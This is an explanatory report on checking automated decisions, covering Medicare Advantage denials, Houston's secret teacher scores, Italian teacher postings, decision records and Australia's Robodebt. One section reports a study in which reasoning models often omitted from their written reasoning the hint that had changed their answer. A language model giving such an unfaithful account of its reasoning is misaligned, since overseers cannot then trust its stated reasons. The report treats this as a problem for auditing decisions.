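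The inspector general of the US health department published an audit of this kind in 2022. It examined a random sample of 250 requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied during one week of June 2019, and found that 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. That is near the bottom of the possible range and far below 90 percent, but it is still a serious failure, because 13 percent of the denials in 2024 would be more than 500,000 requests. The sampled denials covered all kinds of care and were made just before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare, so the audit provides no evidence about nH Predict.

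### Why so few people appeal

Many people do not know that they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey of insured adults, only about four in ten believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. In a survey of working-age adults the same year by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, fewer than half of those who had faced a billing error or a denial had challenged it. People who left a bill unchallenged most often said they did not know they had the right to challenge it. The problem also exists outside American insurance. In the Dutch regulator's survey, nearly two in five people did not know of their right to human intervention.

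Illness and the effort involved also affect who appeals. An appeal may require medical records, a letter from the doctor and several phone calls, and the person who needs the care is often the least able to organise them. Someone in Lokken's position must also decide quickly whether to pay for more days of care or go home. A patient who goes home and later wins has still missed weeks of therapy, which a refund can't replace. If the plaintiffs' allegation about repeated denials is true, even a patient who wins quickly may be denied again.

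Some denials go unchallenged for good reasons. A doctor may send a corrected request or choose another treatment that works as well, and some patients accept that the insurer was right. But appealing the denial of an expensive treatment would be worthwhile even if the chance of success were much lower than four in five, so many of the patients who give up probably don't know how often appeals succeed.

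### Laws that require a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use software to review requests, but only a doctor or another competent health professional may deny one on medical grounds. The software must also consider the patient's history and may not rely only on data about groups. A Texas law passed in 2025 forbids automated systems from making such denials, even in part, and Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each one personally.

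These laws would have little effect on an insurer that already has doctors sign its denials, as Cigna did and UnitedHealth says it does. They also need a rule about review time or independent judgement, and a regulator who checks the records. They protect only some patients, because state insurance laws generally don't bind employers who pay their workers' medical costs directly. The reasoning in the UnitedHealth case also suggests that federal law would displace such rules for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would probably not have protected a Californian in Lokken's situation.

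Medicare Advantage already has its own federal rule requiring a doctor or other qualified professional to review denials made on medical grounds, yet four in five appeals succeed. Denials might be worse without the rule, but a clinician's involvement evidently does not prevent a large number of reversals.

### Federal rules and the WISeR pilot

Since the 2024 coverage year, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare. Their denial rate rose from 6.4 percent in 2023 to 7.7 percent in 2024, but this is weak evidence that the requirement failed. KFF notes that UnitedHealth and others had cut the number of services that need approval, and if they dropped mainly routine ones, the remaining requests would be harder cases. In January 2026 the usual time limit for answering a request for approval fell from 14 days to 7, and insurers must now publish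 how many requests they approve, deny and approve after appeal.

The government is extending prior authorisation to more of traditional Medicare. Its WISeR pilot began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI and other tools to review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. A clinician must approve each denial, but the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so they gain from denying care.

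Because the pilot covers only six states, researchers can compare them with the rest of the country. Savings alone would be a misleading measure, since a wrongful denial saves as much money as a justified one. Appeals would add only a little evidence, because few denials are appealed. In 2022, patients and providers appealed 6.4 percent of traditional Medicare's denials and won 28.7 percent of those appeals. The pilot needs an audit of randomly chosen denials and a check on what happened to the patients.

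### Automatic review and care during an appeal

Automatic review would help people who never appeal. Medicare Advantage has a limited version. If an insurer upholds a denial on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. But the patient still has to make the first appeal, and most people don't.

Having an independent doctor review every denial would be affordable. If each of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 took half an hour to review at $150 an hour (an invented rate), the total would be about $310 million, or a little over $9 for each of the 33 million members. Finding enough doctors would be harder, and hurried doctors might only confirm the insurer's decision. A regulator could start with the denials that do the most harm when they are wrong, such as those that end care already under way.

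For these patients, continued care during the appeal may matter more than a better reviewer. A hospital patient on Medicare who challenges her discharge in time generally does not have to pay for the extra days until noon on the day after the independent reviewer decides. But a Medicare Advantage patient in a nursing home who stays past the date in the notice must pay for the extra days if she loses her appeal.

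If cover continued during appeals, insurers would pay for some unnecessary days of care, and more people would appeal just to stay longer. Those costs are limited if the reviewer decides within a few days, and an insurer can bear them far more easily than a 91-year-old with a broken leg. Insurers would also have a reason to want appeals decided quickly, because at present the patient bears the cost of a slow appeal.

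## Teachers rated and posted by software: records that allow a decision to be checked

Teachers in Houston, Texas, who faced dismissal over a low score from a software company had a right to a hearing, but neither they nor the school district could check how the company had calculated the score. In Italy, a program assigned teachers to schools hundreds of kilometres from home, and the education ministry could not explain the assignments. Courts in both countries objected, and their reasons help to show what records an organisation must keep so that others can check its decisions.

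### Houston's secret score

From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston district rated teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher contributed to her pupils' progress in standardised tests. Pupils' results made up half of the overall rating at first and 30 percent in 2014–15. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a program called EVAAS.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes the method in outline. The program compares the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the result could vary by chance:

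**index = difference from average progress / standard error**

An index from −1 up to 1 meant "no detectable difference", from −2 up to −1 meant "below", and under −2 meant "well below".

Suppose a teacher's pupils progressed 4.2 points less than average and the standard error is 2.0 (these figures are invented). Her index is −2.10, so she is rated "well below". If the standard error were 2.2, the same results would give −1.91 and a better rating. To check her rating, she therefore needs to know how SAS calculated both numbers. She may also have been unlucky. If chance variation follows a bell curve, about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers will fall below −2 in a given year.

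In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, but between 20 and 25 percent of these teachers left each year. The district evaluated principals on whether it met this goal. It said it did not dismiss anyone solely because of a score, but its letters to four teachers cited insufficient growth "as reflected by value-added scores".

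The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to align their ratings of classroom teaching with the scores. The district denied this, and no court ruled on it. If the allegation was true, the human part of the evaluation mostly repeated the software's scores.

### The due process ruling

The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, sued in 2014 together with individual teachers. The US Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property without due process of law, and courts treat a teacher's right to her job during her contract as property. Earlier cases required a school to give the reason for a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error.

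Judge Stephen Smith found on 4 May 2017 that the evidence amply supported the teachers on this point. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, and the district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had. A teacher could cross-examine witnesses at a hearing, but none of them could show her how the program had calculated a score of −2.10.

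Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and questioned its director, but the appeal court held that this was not enough without the samples. The Houston teachers were in a similar position, because the district had given them a general description of EVAAS but not the means to repeat the calculation.

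The district replied that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider, an argument that had succeeded in *Loomis*. Smith rejected it because the district had an official goal of removing most of the teachers with low scores, and he did not believe a hearing officer could freely ignore the score that put a teacher in that group.

He did not order SAS to reveal its formula. If a public body's use of a secret formula for dismissals makes due process impossible, the remedy is to end the policy while leaving the formula secret. The CJEU later chose a different solution for credit scores, letting a regulator or court examine the secret.

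### One correction and everyone else's score

The district told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual teacher's score, even after finding a mistake, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district. That analysis could change every other teacher's report.

Suppose three teachers' pupils progress by 10, 6 and 2 points, and each teacher is scored against the average. The average is 6, so the teachers score +4, 0 and −4. If the first result is then corrected to 4, the average falls to 4 and the scores become 0, +2 and −2. The other two teachers' scores have risen although nothing in their own classes has changed.

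Smith concluded that a teacher cannot verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's. He was right in principle, but in a real state one mistake would usually have a tiny effect. Among 10,000 teachers, the same correction would move the average by 0.0006 points, which could change a teacher's rating only if her score were almost exactly at a threshold. A faulty test file from a large group of schools would matter more, and a teacher who saw only her own data could not detect it.

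### What the teachers won

The teachers lost their other claims. Smith rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure of good teaching, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. He also rejected their claims that the system was unconstitutionally vague and denied them equal protection. The teachers therefore had a good case that they should be able to check whether SAS had followed its own formula, but they had no constitutional right to a better one.

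Smith's ruling let the due process claim go to trial without deciding it, and the parties settled in October 2017. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed not to dismiss teachers because of "unverifiable" scores. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release by the national teachers' union AFT, states the condition more precisely, saying that the district may not use a score for dismissal as long as the teacher cannot independently test or challenge it. The settlement therefore does not rule out a score that teachers can reproduce.

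### Italian teachers posted far from home

In 2015 Italy hired large numbers of teachers for permanent posts. Candidates listed the provinces and kinds of post they wanted, and the law required the ministry to go through these preferences in order. A program assigned the posts. Some experienced teachers from Bari had asked for upper secondary schools, but the program gave them lower secondary posts in distant provinces and in subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, colleagues ranked below them received the posts near home.

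The order of the hiring phases may explain some of this. The ministry filled existing vacancies first and additional posts in a later phase, so a highly ranked teacher could receive a distant post before posts near her home became available. If so, the program may have worked as specified, and the mistake was the order officials had chosen. Teachers could not find out whether this had happened, because the ministry gave no reasons for individual postings.

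Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, ruled for the teachers in April 2019. In *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019), the court welcomed automation for procedures like this one, which apply fixed criteria to huge numbers of applications, because software can be faster than officials and excludes their negligence and malice. It treated the algorithm as an administrative act, subject to the same principles as any other. The ministry must disclose who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, which priorities it follows and which data it uses. It must also explain the legal rule behind the formula in words that citizens and judges can understand.

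The procedure was invalid because nobody could understand how the program had assigned the posts. The results also seemed to conflict with the law on preferences. The teachers got better posts before the judgment because the court had ordered the ministry in August 2017 to reconsider their cases. By the 2018–19 school year, about three years after the original assignments, they were teaching in upper secondary schools.

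### The three requirements

A second case concerned the transfer of teachers in 2016, again to distant provinces although posts were free in the ones they preferred. In the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the court drew three requirements from European law, which it repeated in its judgment no. 881 of February 2020:

- *Knowability.* People have a right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic, in a form they can understand.
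- *No exclusively algorithmic decision.* Some human contribution must be able to check, confirm or reject the result.
- *Non-discrimination.* Whoever uses the algorithm must correct factors that make the data inaccurate and prevent discriminatory effects, even if the algorithm is knowable and a person takes part.

The second requirement is based on Article 22 of the GDPR but is stricter, because the court did not mention the article's exceptions. It is also in tension with the April ruling's praise for sorting applications without human intervention. One way to reconcile the two is to let the software assign the posts, provided that an official can examine and reverse a result when a teacher objects, although this would be human review rather than a human final decision.

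The December judgment also went further than the April one because it upheld an objection to the opacity of the method itself, whereas the teachers in the earlier case had shown particular breaches of the law. The ministry had assumed that whatever its program did was lawful, but the Consiglio di Stato held that it had to prove this and explain how the program worked. The court also rejected commercial secrecy as a defence, because companies that supply software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency this requires. Under this rule a company like SAS would have to disclose its formula in Italy, whereas Smith would have let it keep the formula secret, though it would have lost the customer.

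Other countries have also allowed access to the source code of public algorithms. The law professor Ferrari Zumbini reports in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that French law has treated this code as an administrative document since 2016. In September 2025 Spain's supreme court gave a non-profit organisation access to the code of a program that decides who qualifies for a social subsidy. Ferrari Zumbini warns that complete disclosure can overwhelm people with technical material they can't use. Source code also shows only what a program would do with any given input, not which input it received about a particular teacher on a particular day.

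### What Law 132 adds

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, which reserves court decisions for human judges, also covers public administration. Article 14 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025) requires public bodies that use AI to ensure that people can know how it works and that its use is traceable. The AI may only support the decision, and a person remains solely responsible for it.

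Article 14 does not specify what records officials must keep or for how long. It gives public bodies no extra money for the task, and Article 3 of the law rules out new duties beyond those in the EU's AI Act. The law also uses the Act's definition of AI, which is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The program that posted the teachers may have been of this kind. If so, Article 14 would not apply to the sort of software that led to the Italian rulings, and a teacher would still have to rely on those rulings.

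In July 2026 the government sent parliament a draft decree with more detailed protection for workers, the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). According to its explanatory note, a person would have to make every final decision on hiring, dismissal or discipline. Workers could ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main factors it used. The person deciding could depart from the software's result where necessary, but would have to give adequate reasons. The note mentions no similar duty for someone who follows the software. A busy manager would then find it easier to follow the result than to depart from it, and the records might contain no reasons for dismissals based on the software's result.

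### A record for one teacher

A sufficient record would let someone who was not present check each step. The table gives an entirely invented example for the teacher with an index of −2.10.

| What the record holds | Entry | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and source | Two years of maths results for 48 pupils, from the state file of 12 June; class list of 30 May | Six pupils had moved to another class in October |
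| Model version and settings | Version 3.2; includes pupils with one missing result | The company used a different setting for other teachers |
| Output | −4.2 points; standard error 2.0; index −2.10 | Someone miscalculated or miscopied a number |
| Threshold | "Well below" means under −2.00 | The district moved the limit after seeing the scores |
| Rule applied | Two "well below" ratings in a row permit dismissal | Last year's rating was only "below" |
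| Reviewer | Deputy principal, 20 June, 2.10 to 2.25 p.m. | The dismissal letter went out on 19 June |
| What the reviewer saw | The index and rating only | She could not have noticed the wrong class list |
| Changes and reasons | No change; "score confirms concerns" | The reason would fit any teacher with a low score |

Suppose the teacher spots the six pupils on the class list. The company removes them and reruns the same version of the software. The difference is now −3.4 points and the standard error is 2.1, so her index is −1.62 and her rating is "below". The district no longer has grounds to dismiss her under its rule. She needed the class list to know what to correct, and the company had to use the old version of the software so that everyone could be sure the correction alone had changed the result.

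The teacher could check the class list, the dates and last year's rating herself. She would need an expert with access to the software and to other teachers' data to check the settings and the calculation. Even then, the record would not show whether test results are a good measure of teaching. Someone would have to compare many records to prove the Houston teachers' claim that the method put teachers of pupils still learning English at risk of lower scores.

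Records of the Italian postings would need different entries. The most useful would be a list of the posts open when the program reached each teacher, with the name or code of whoever received the post she wanted. This would show whether the program had ignored her preference or the ministry had released the post too late.

### From logs to sufficient records

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that traceability serves governance because records of how people built a system and what it did let others hold someone responsible. Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh call a related idea reviewability. They divide automated decision-making into stages, from commissioning and building the model to making decisions and investigating them afterwards, and ask what an organisation should record at each stage. In Houston, such a review would include the contract with SAS, because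 the district had agreed to buy scores that it could not check.

Cobbe and her colleagues left the format of the records to later work. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes one for individual decisions. A reader who has only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, see how far it may be relied on, repeat it or learn why that is impossible, and challenge it. The record must also be true. From these uses Brandes derives ten questions. The table above covers the claim, the evidence, who decided, the rule and the result, but only part of the other five:

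- Why did the matter need a decision at all? Perhaps her score was low but her lesson observations were good.
- What does the result not establish? A low rating does not prove that she teaches badly.
- What must stay true for it to stand? The class list must be correct.
- Can anyone repeat it? SAS could, but the district could not.
- Where and on what grounds can she challenge it?

A full and accurate record is useful even when the decision was wrong, because it lets a reviewer find the mistake.

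Brandes tested how much of this a computer can check, using 164 versions of three invented records. Each version had a single defect. A standard format check rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It even accepted a record with a blank claim, rule and route of appeal. Better checks can detect blank fields, but no check that reads only the record can establish whether it is true. Because Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, the numbers illustrate the problem but do not measure how often it occurs in practice.

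The paper's small sample of real records suggests that empty formulas are common. EU law requires online platforms to give a statement of reasons when they remove a post. Of 25 such statements, 18 had no free text explaining why the post fell under the rule. A language model graded the statements and the author checked the grades, so the exact figure is tentative. A district could also fill in every row of the teacher's table with empty formulas, like the deputy principal's "score confirms concerns".

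A false record is worse than an empty one. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who changed the timing or content of records, or falsified them. The best protection is a second record that the decision-maker does not control. If the school's timetable shows that the deputy principal was teaching from 2 to 3 p.m., a review she recorded at 2.10 p.m. needs an explanation.

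### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that make it possible to trace how they function. The logs must include events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. Systems that evaluate workers are on the high-risk list, so a European version of EVAAS would probably have to comply from December 2027.

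The article specifies minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. For systems that rate teachers, the article does not expressly require logs to include the threshold, the rule, what a reviewer saw, or why she agreed. This is understandable in a law about product design, because a supplier cannot log a conversation in a principal's office. But a school could have a compliant system and still be unable to reconstruct how it decided to dismiss a teacher.

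Logs may also be deleted before a court needs them. The Act requires suppliers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. The Houston teachers sued in 2014 over a system introduced in 2011 and got their ruling in 2017. The teachers from Bari waited more than three years for theirs. An organisation that deleted its logs after six months would have lost most of the evidence in both cases.

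### Reasons written by a language model

EVAAS produced a number without reasons. If a school asked a language model whether to renew a teacher's contract, the model would give several paragraphs of reasons, and many models would also write out intermediate steps before answering. All of this text is part of the model's output and may leave out what influenced the answer, so it may not be an accurate record of how the decision came about.

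Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had presumably caused the change. They then checked whether the model had mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent, so in most cases a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but not what had prompted it.

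The experiment used models from early 2025 and artificial hints, so the percentages may not apply to current models or to personnel files. But it shows that a model's written reasoning can't be treated as a record of what caused its answer. The reasons people give have the same weakness, as the war-crimes experiment with judges showed.

When a model makes the recommendation, a school can repeat the request with one detail changed. If a teacher suspects that a note about her union membership counted against her, the school could run the request 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. If the model recommends dismissal 30 times with the note and 12 times without (invented figures), the note affects the recommendation, even if the model's written reasons don't mention it. A single run of each would prove little, because models usually generate text partly at random.

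For this test the school needs the exact request, every document the model received, the model's version and settings, and its full answer. The school should also keep the model's written reasoning as evidence, since it may show, for example, that the model confused two teachers. The school also needs continued access to the same model, which it may lose if it rents the model over the internet and the company withdraws it. A school that rents its model should therefore run the test before it dismisses anyone.

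### Privacy, storage and security

To check her score, a teacher would need data that are mostly about other people. Smith noted that she would need the results of all her pupils, past and present, and of the pupils across the state with whom the program compared them. Replacing names with codes helps, but she could still recognise many children in her own class from their results. An independent auditor could protect the children better by rerunning the calculation and giving her only the outcome. But she would then have to trust the auditor, and the Houston settlement required that teachers be able to test a score independently.

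Storing the records costs little. If each teacher's records took up one megabyte, a year of records for 10,000 teachers would fit into 10 gigabytes. Keeping an old version of the software working for several years costs more, and so does paying reviewers for the time they spend writing down their reasons. At five minutes per teacher, 10,000 reviews would take about 830 hours.

A collection of pupils' results, staff ratings and reviewers' notes would also attract hackers, and an employee could try to change an entry after a complaint. To detect such changes, the district could deposit a digital fingerprint of each record with an outside body on the day of the decision. The fingerprint is a short code, calculated from the record, that changes if anyone alters the text. It reveals nothing about the teacher or her pupils, but it can't show that the original entry was true.

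The district can limit these risks by deleting records once the time for appeals has passed and no dispute is open. It can also keep the reviewers' detailed notes only for decisions that harm someone, while keeping the data, score and outcome for every teacher under codes instead of names. This is better than keeping records only for dismissed teachers, because people could still look up a colleague with the same score who kept her job.

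## Robodebt in Australia: unlawful debts and the burden of proof

Robodebt is the popular name for a system that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The system divided a person's pay into equal fortnightly amounts and treated the result as her actual income. Anyone with a year's payslips could have checked this calculation, whereas the Houston teachers would have needed secret code and other people's data to check their scores. The government had no legal authority to claim debts based on this averaging alone, but it kept doing so for years after a tribunal began to reject the method.

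### From a tax record to a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, which recipients report to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement with the victims, describes how the system used those reports:

1. The software took a person's employment income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights under review.
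2. It compared each averaged amount with the income she had reported.
3. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, it sent her a letter asking her to confirm or correct her income by a certain date.
4. If she did not reply, or sent too little evidence, it treated the averaged amounts as true and calculated a debt.
5. The government could then take the money from her tax refund or bank account.

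Suppose a student earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully reports no income. Her employer's tax record shows A$13,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight, so it counts A$6,500 as undeclared income for the period in which she earned nothing.

If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule), the supposed overpayment is (500 − 100) × 0.5 = A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over 13 fortnights. Robodebt also added a 10 percent "recovery fee", so she would owe A$2,860.

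A second student might hide A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefit and earn nothing in the rest of the year. Her tax record and her reports to Centrelink would look the same as the first student's, so the software would calculate the same debt for her, although under the invented rule she would have been overpaid by A$5,850. The yearly figure would give officials a reason to question both students, but it would not prove that either owed anything.

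The fault in Robodebt lay in a rule that treated a person's average income as what they actually earned each fortnight. The software made no prediction and did the division correctly, and averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), the law professor Terry Carney finds it a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making at all, since it mostly automated an existing comparison of records and removed the human investigation.

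### Debts without legal authority

In December 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that officials had to use the income a person actually received in each fortnight, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who became the first president of Australia's new review tribunal. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed.

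A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, later investigated how this happened. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Commission's finding that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

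The government did not give up its legal position until November 2019, when it consented to Federal Court orders in a test case, *Amato*, declaring one of these debts invalid because the information officials had could not show that the person owed the money. Murphy's 2021 judgment made a similar declaration for everyone in the class action. A debt was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and officials had relied solely on averaged tax data, without other evidence that the person's income was steady. Averaging could therefore still support a claim against someone whose employer confirmed a constant wage.

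A debt could be invalid even if the person had been overpaid. Some people probably had been, and the government used this as a defence. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action got no money from the 2021 settlement, largely because officials had calculated their debts from payslips and bank statements instead of averaged income.

### Who has to prove a debt

Robodebt required benefit recipients to prove that they did not owe money, whereas a lender who sues over an unpaid loan has to prove that the borrower owes it. Murphy notes that people often struggled to find payslips, bank statements and letters from former employers, sometimes for periods several years earlier. Someone who failed to reply might have moved house, fallen ill or lost the papers, none of which shows that they hid income.

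In 2016, Parliament also removed a six-year limit on recovering such debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended restoring the limit on the grounds that there was no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. This reasoning directly applies the principle of equality before the law.

The letters did little to help people defend themselves. The first said that the tax office's information differed from the recipient's, and the second gave the amount owed and mentioned the right to a review. According to Carney, the government kept the details of the method secret. If it had written "we divided your yearly pay by 26", the student would have known at once what had gone wrong and which payslips to send.

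### What the human checks had done

Officials already compared tax and benefit records before 2015. According to Kyrou, compliance officers in those years examined the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and often asked the recipient and her employer for more information. Under Robodebt they stopped doing this, and in most cases no person was involved.

Carney reports that officials had calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand, whereas the automated system raised 20,000 a week. The system can't have kept up that pace for long, because at that rate it would have raised the 794,000 debts he counts in total in about 40 weeks. But the speed changed who received a demand. An officer with time for 100 files will choose the 100 most suspicious, while an agency that can process every file at almost no cost has little reason to leave out weak cases.

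CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Royal Commission as concluding that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Putting an officer back in the process would have helped only if she could obtain payslips and drop the case when no evidence proved a debt. An officer told to use averaged income would have raised the same unlawful debts more slowly.

### The case for automation

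The government's main argument for Robodebt was financial. It expected the 2015 budget package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Another possible argument for automation is consistency. Software applies the same rule to everyone, while officers differ in how closely they look. If officers check only the largest discrepancies, many people will also keep smaller overpayments.

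Cost is a weaker argument against checking each debt than it seems. If an officer spent two hours on each case at A$60 an hour (both figures are invented), checking all 794,000 debts would have cost about A$95 million, a small part of the expected saving. Finding enough trained officers would have been harder. Proper checks would also have reduced the saving, because people did not owe some of the money.

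The same formula was accurate for a clerk on a steady salary and wrong for a student with a summer job. Consistency did not justify using it for both, because they differed in when they earned their income, which matters for the benefit. The law already had a rule that applied equally to both, which was to count what each person earned in each fortnight.

### Hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

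People could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace an official's decision with its own. According to Kyrou, the tribunal's first tier questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114. Other counts are lower. Murphy mentions about 29 rejections up to the end of May 2017, and Carney mentions about 210 rulings that found the method unlawful.

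Carney made one of these rulings himself as a tribunal member in March 2017. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to answer particular legal questions. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not address two of the questions. Carney set the debt aside. The department concluded that it had no grounds to appeal, but in later cases it did not tell the tribunal about his ruling.

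First-tier hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. An appeal would have gone to a second tier, which usually did publish. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The government did not appeal any of the adverse rulings. It justified its continued use of averaging by pointing out that some tribunal members accepted the method, although an appeal was the obvious way to settle the disagreement among members.

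Carney calculates that about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. Recipients first had to go through two internal reviews, and the department often refused or delayed the formal decision they needed before they could apply. The system could raise 20,000 debts a week, so the 431 adverse rulings covered fewer debts than it could raise in four hours.

A successful appeal in American health insurance reveals little about the next patient's denial because the medical facts differ, but every Robodebt debt that relied on income averaging alone had the same legal defect. A single sound ruling was therefore enough to show what was wrong with hundreds of thousands of others. However, the tribunal could correct only the case before it, so the department could accept each defeat, cancel that one debt and continue to pursue everyone who had not appealed.

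### Refunds and compensation

Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney puts the number of people higher, at 526,000. Victims told the court about hardship, anxiety and shame at being called welfare cheats. One mother said her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for a debt he did not owe.

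The government announced refunds in May 2020. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, mainly in place of interest on the money the government had held. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen. These documents supported a more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two victims sought to reopen the settlement, and the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more.

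Beach approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million for compensation, from which the court awarded A$35 million to the company that had helped finance the appeal. People from whom the government collected money on an invalid debt can generally choose a payment of A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who paid nothing can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone who suffered more can ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

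Robodebt was meant to save the government money but lost a great deal by either of two estimates. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure is misleading if it includes refunds and cancelled debts, as Carney's similar total does, because the government had no right to that money. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) gives a cost of about A$565 million, which the latest settlement would raise to about A$1.1 billion.

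### Four ways to stop a system-wide error

The class action helped people who would never have appealed. Murphy estimated that about 394,000 people could recover compensation through it. But class actions are much better at recovering money than at preventing its loss, and lawyers filed this one in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began. Murphy also doubted that anyone could have brought the case if the law firm had not agreed to charge only if it won.

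Publishing the tribunal's decisions would have been cheaper and quicker. A student who found Carney's ruling online in 2017 could have sent a copy to Centrelink, and journalists could have counted how often the government lost. But publication alone would not have forced the department to stop, because it already knew about the rulings.

An oversight body could examine a rule before anyone receives a demand. Australia already had the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. According to Carney, the Royal Commission found that the Ombudsman's office had left strong powers unused and kept its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. A new auditor would therefore need technical skill, independence and a duty to publish such doubts.

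The law could also require an agency to suspend a system after repeated tribunal defeats. For example, ten rulings against the agency on the same legal ground could oblige it to stop collecting the affected debts until a court decided the question. The tribunal had ruled against Robodebt about 29 times by the end of May 2017, so this rule would have stopped it some two and a half years earlier. If the court found that the tribunal was wrong, the agency could collect the valid debts later, though some evidence might be lost. Cases that the agency settles should count towards the ten, or it could avoid the limit by settling with everyone who appeals.

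Without a duty to suspend, suspension depends on the government's goodwill. Australian officials did pause some debt recovery after a 2024 ruling on how they had assigned income to fortnights. Carney contrasts this with Britain, where the government refused to change its Universal Credit benefit after similar findings against it because rebuilding the system would cost too much. A duty to suspend, combined with published rulings that let outsiders count the government's losses, would probably have limited the damage from Robodebt more than any other measure.

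### What has become law

Two of the Royal Commission's recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. One asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. The other asks it to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government counted 56 recommendations and accepted them all, at least in principle, but these two only asked it to consider changes.

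Neither the framework nor the auditing body had become law when Carney reviewed the reforms in 2026. The government had consulted the public on a framework from November 2024, and in July 2026 it committed itself to developing one. Parliament has passed several related reforms:

- *A new tribunal.* A 2024 act replaced the old tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for policy, and it can compel agencies to attend hearings. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies. The act also created a senior panel whose guidance other members must consider, and revived a council that can investigate systemic problems.
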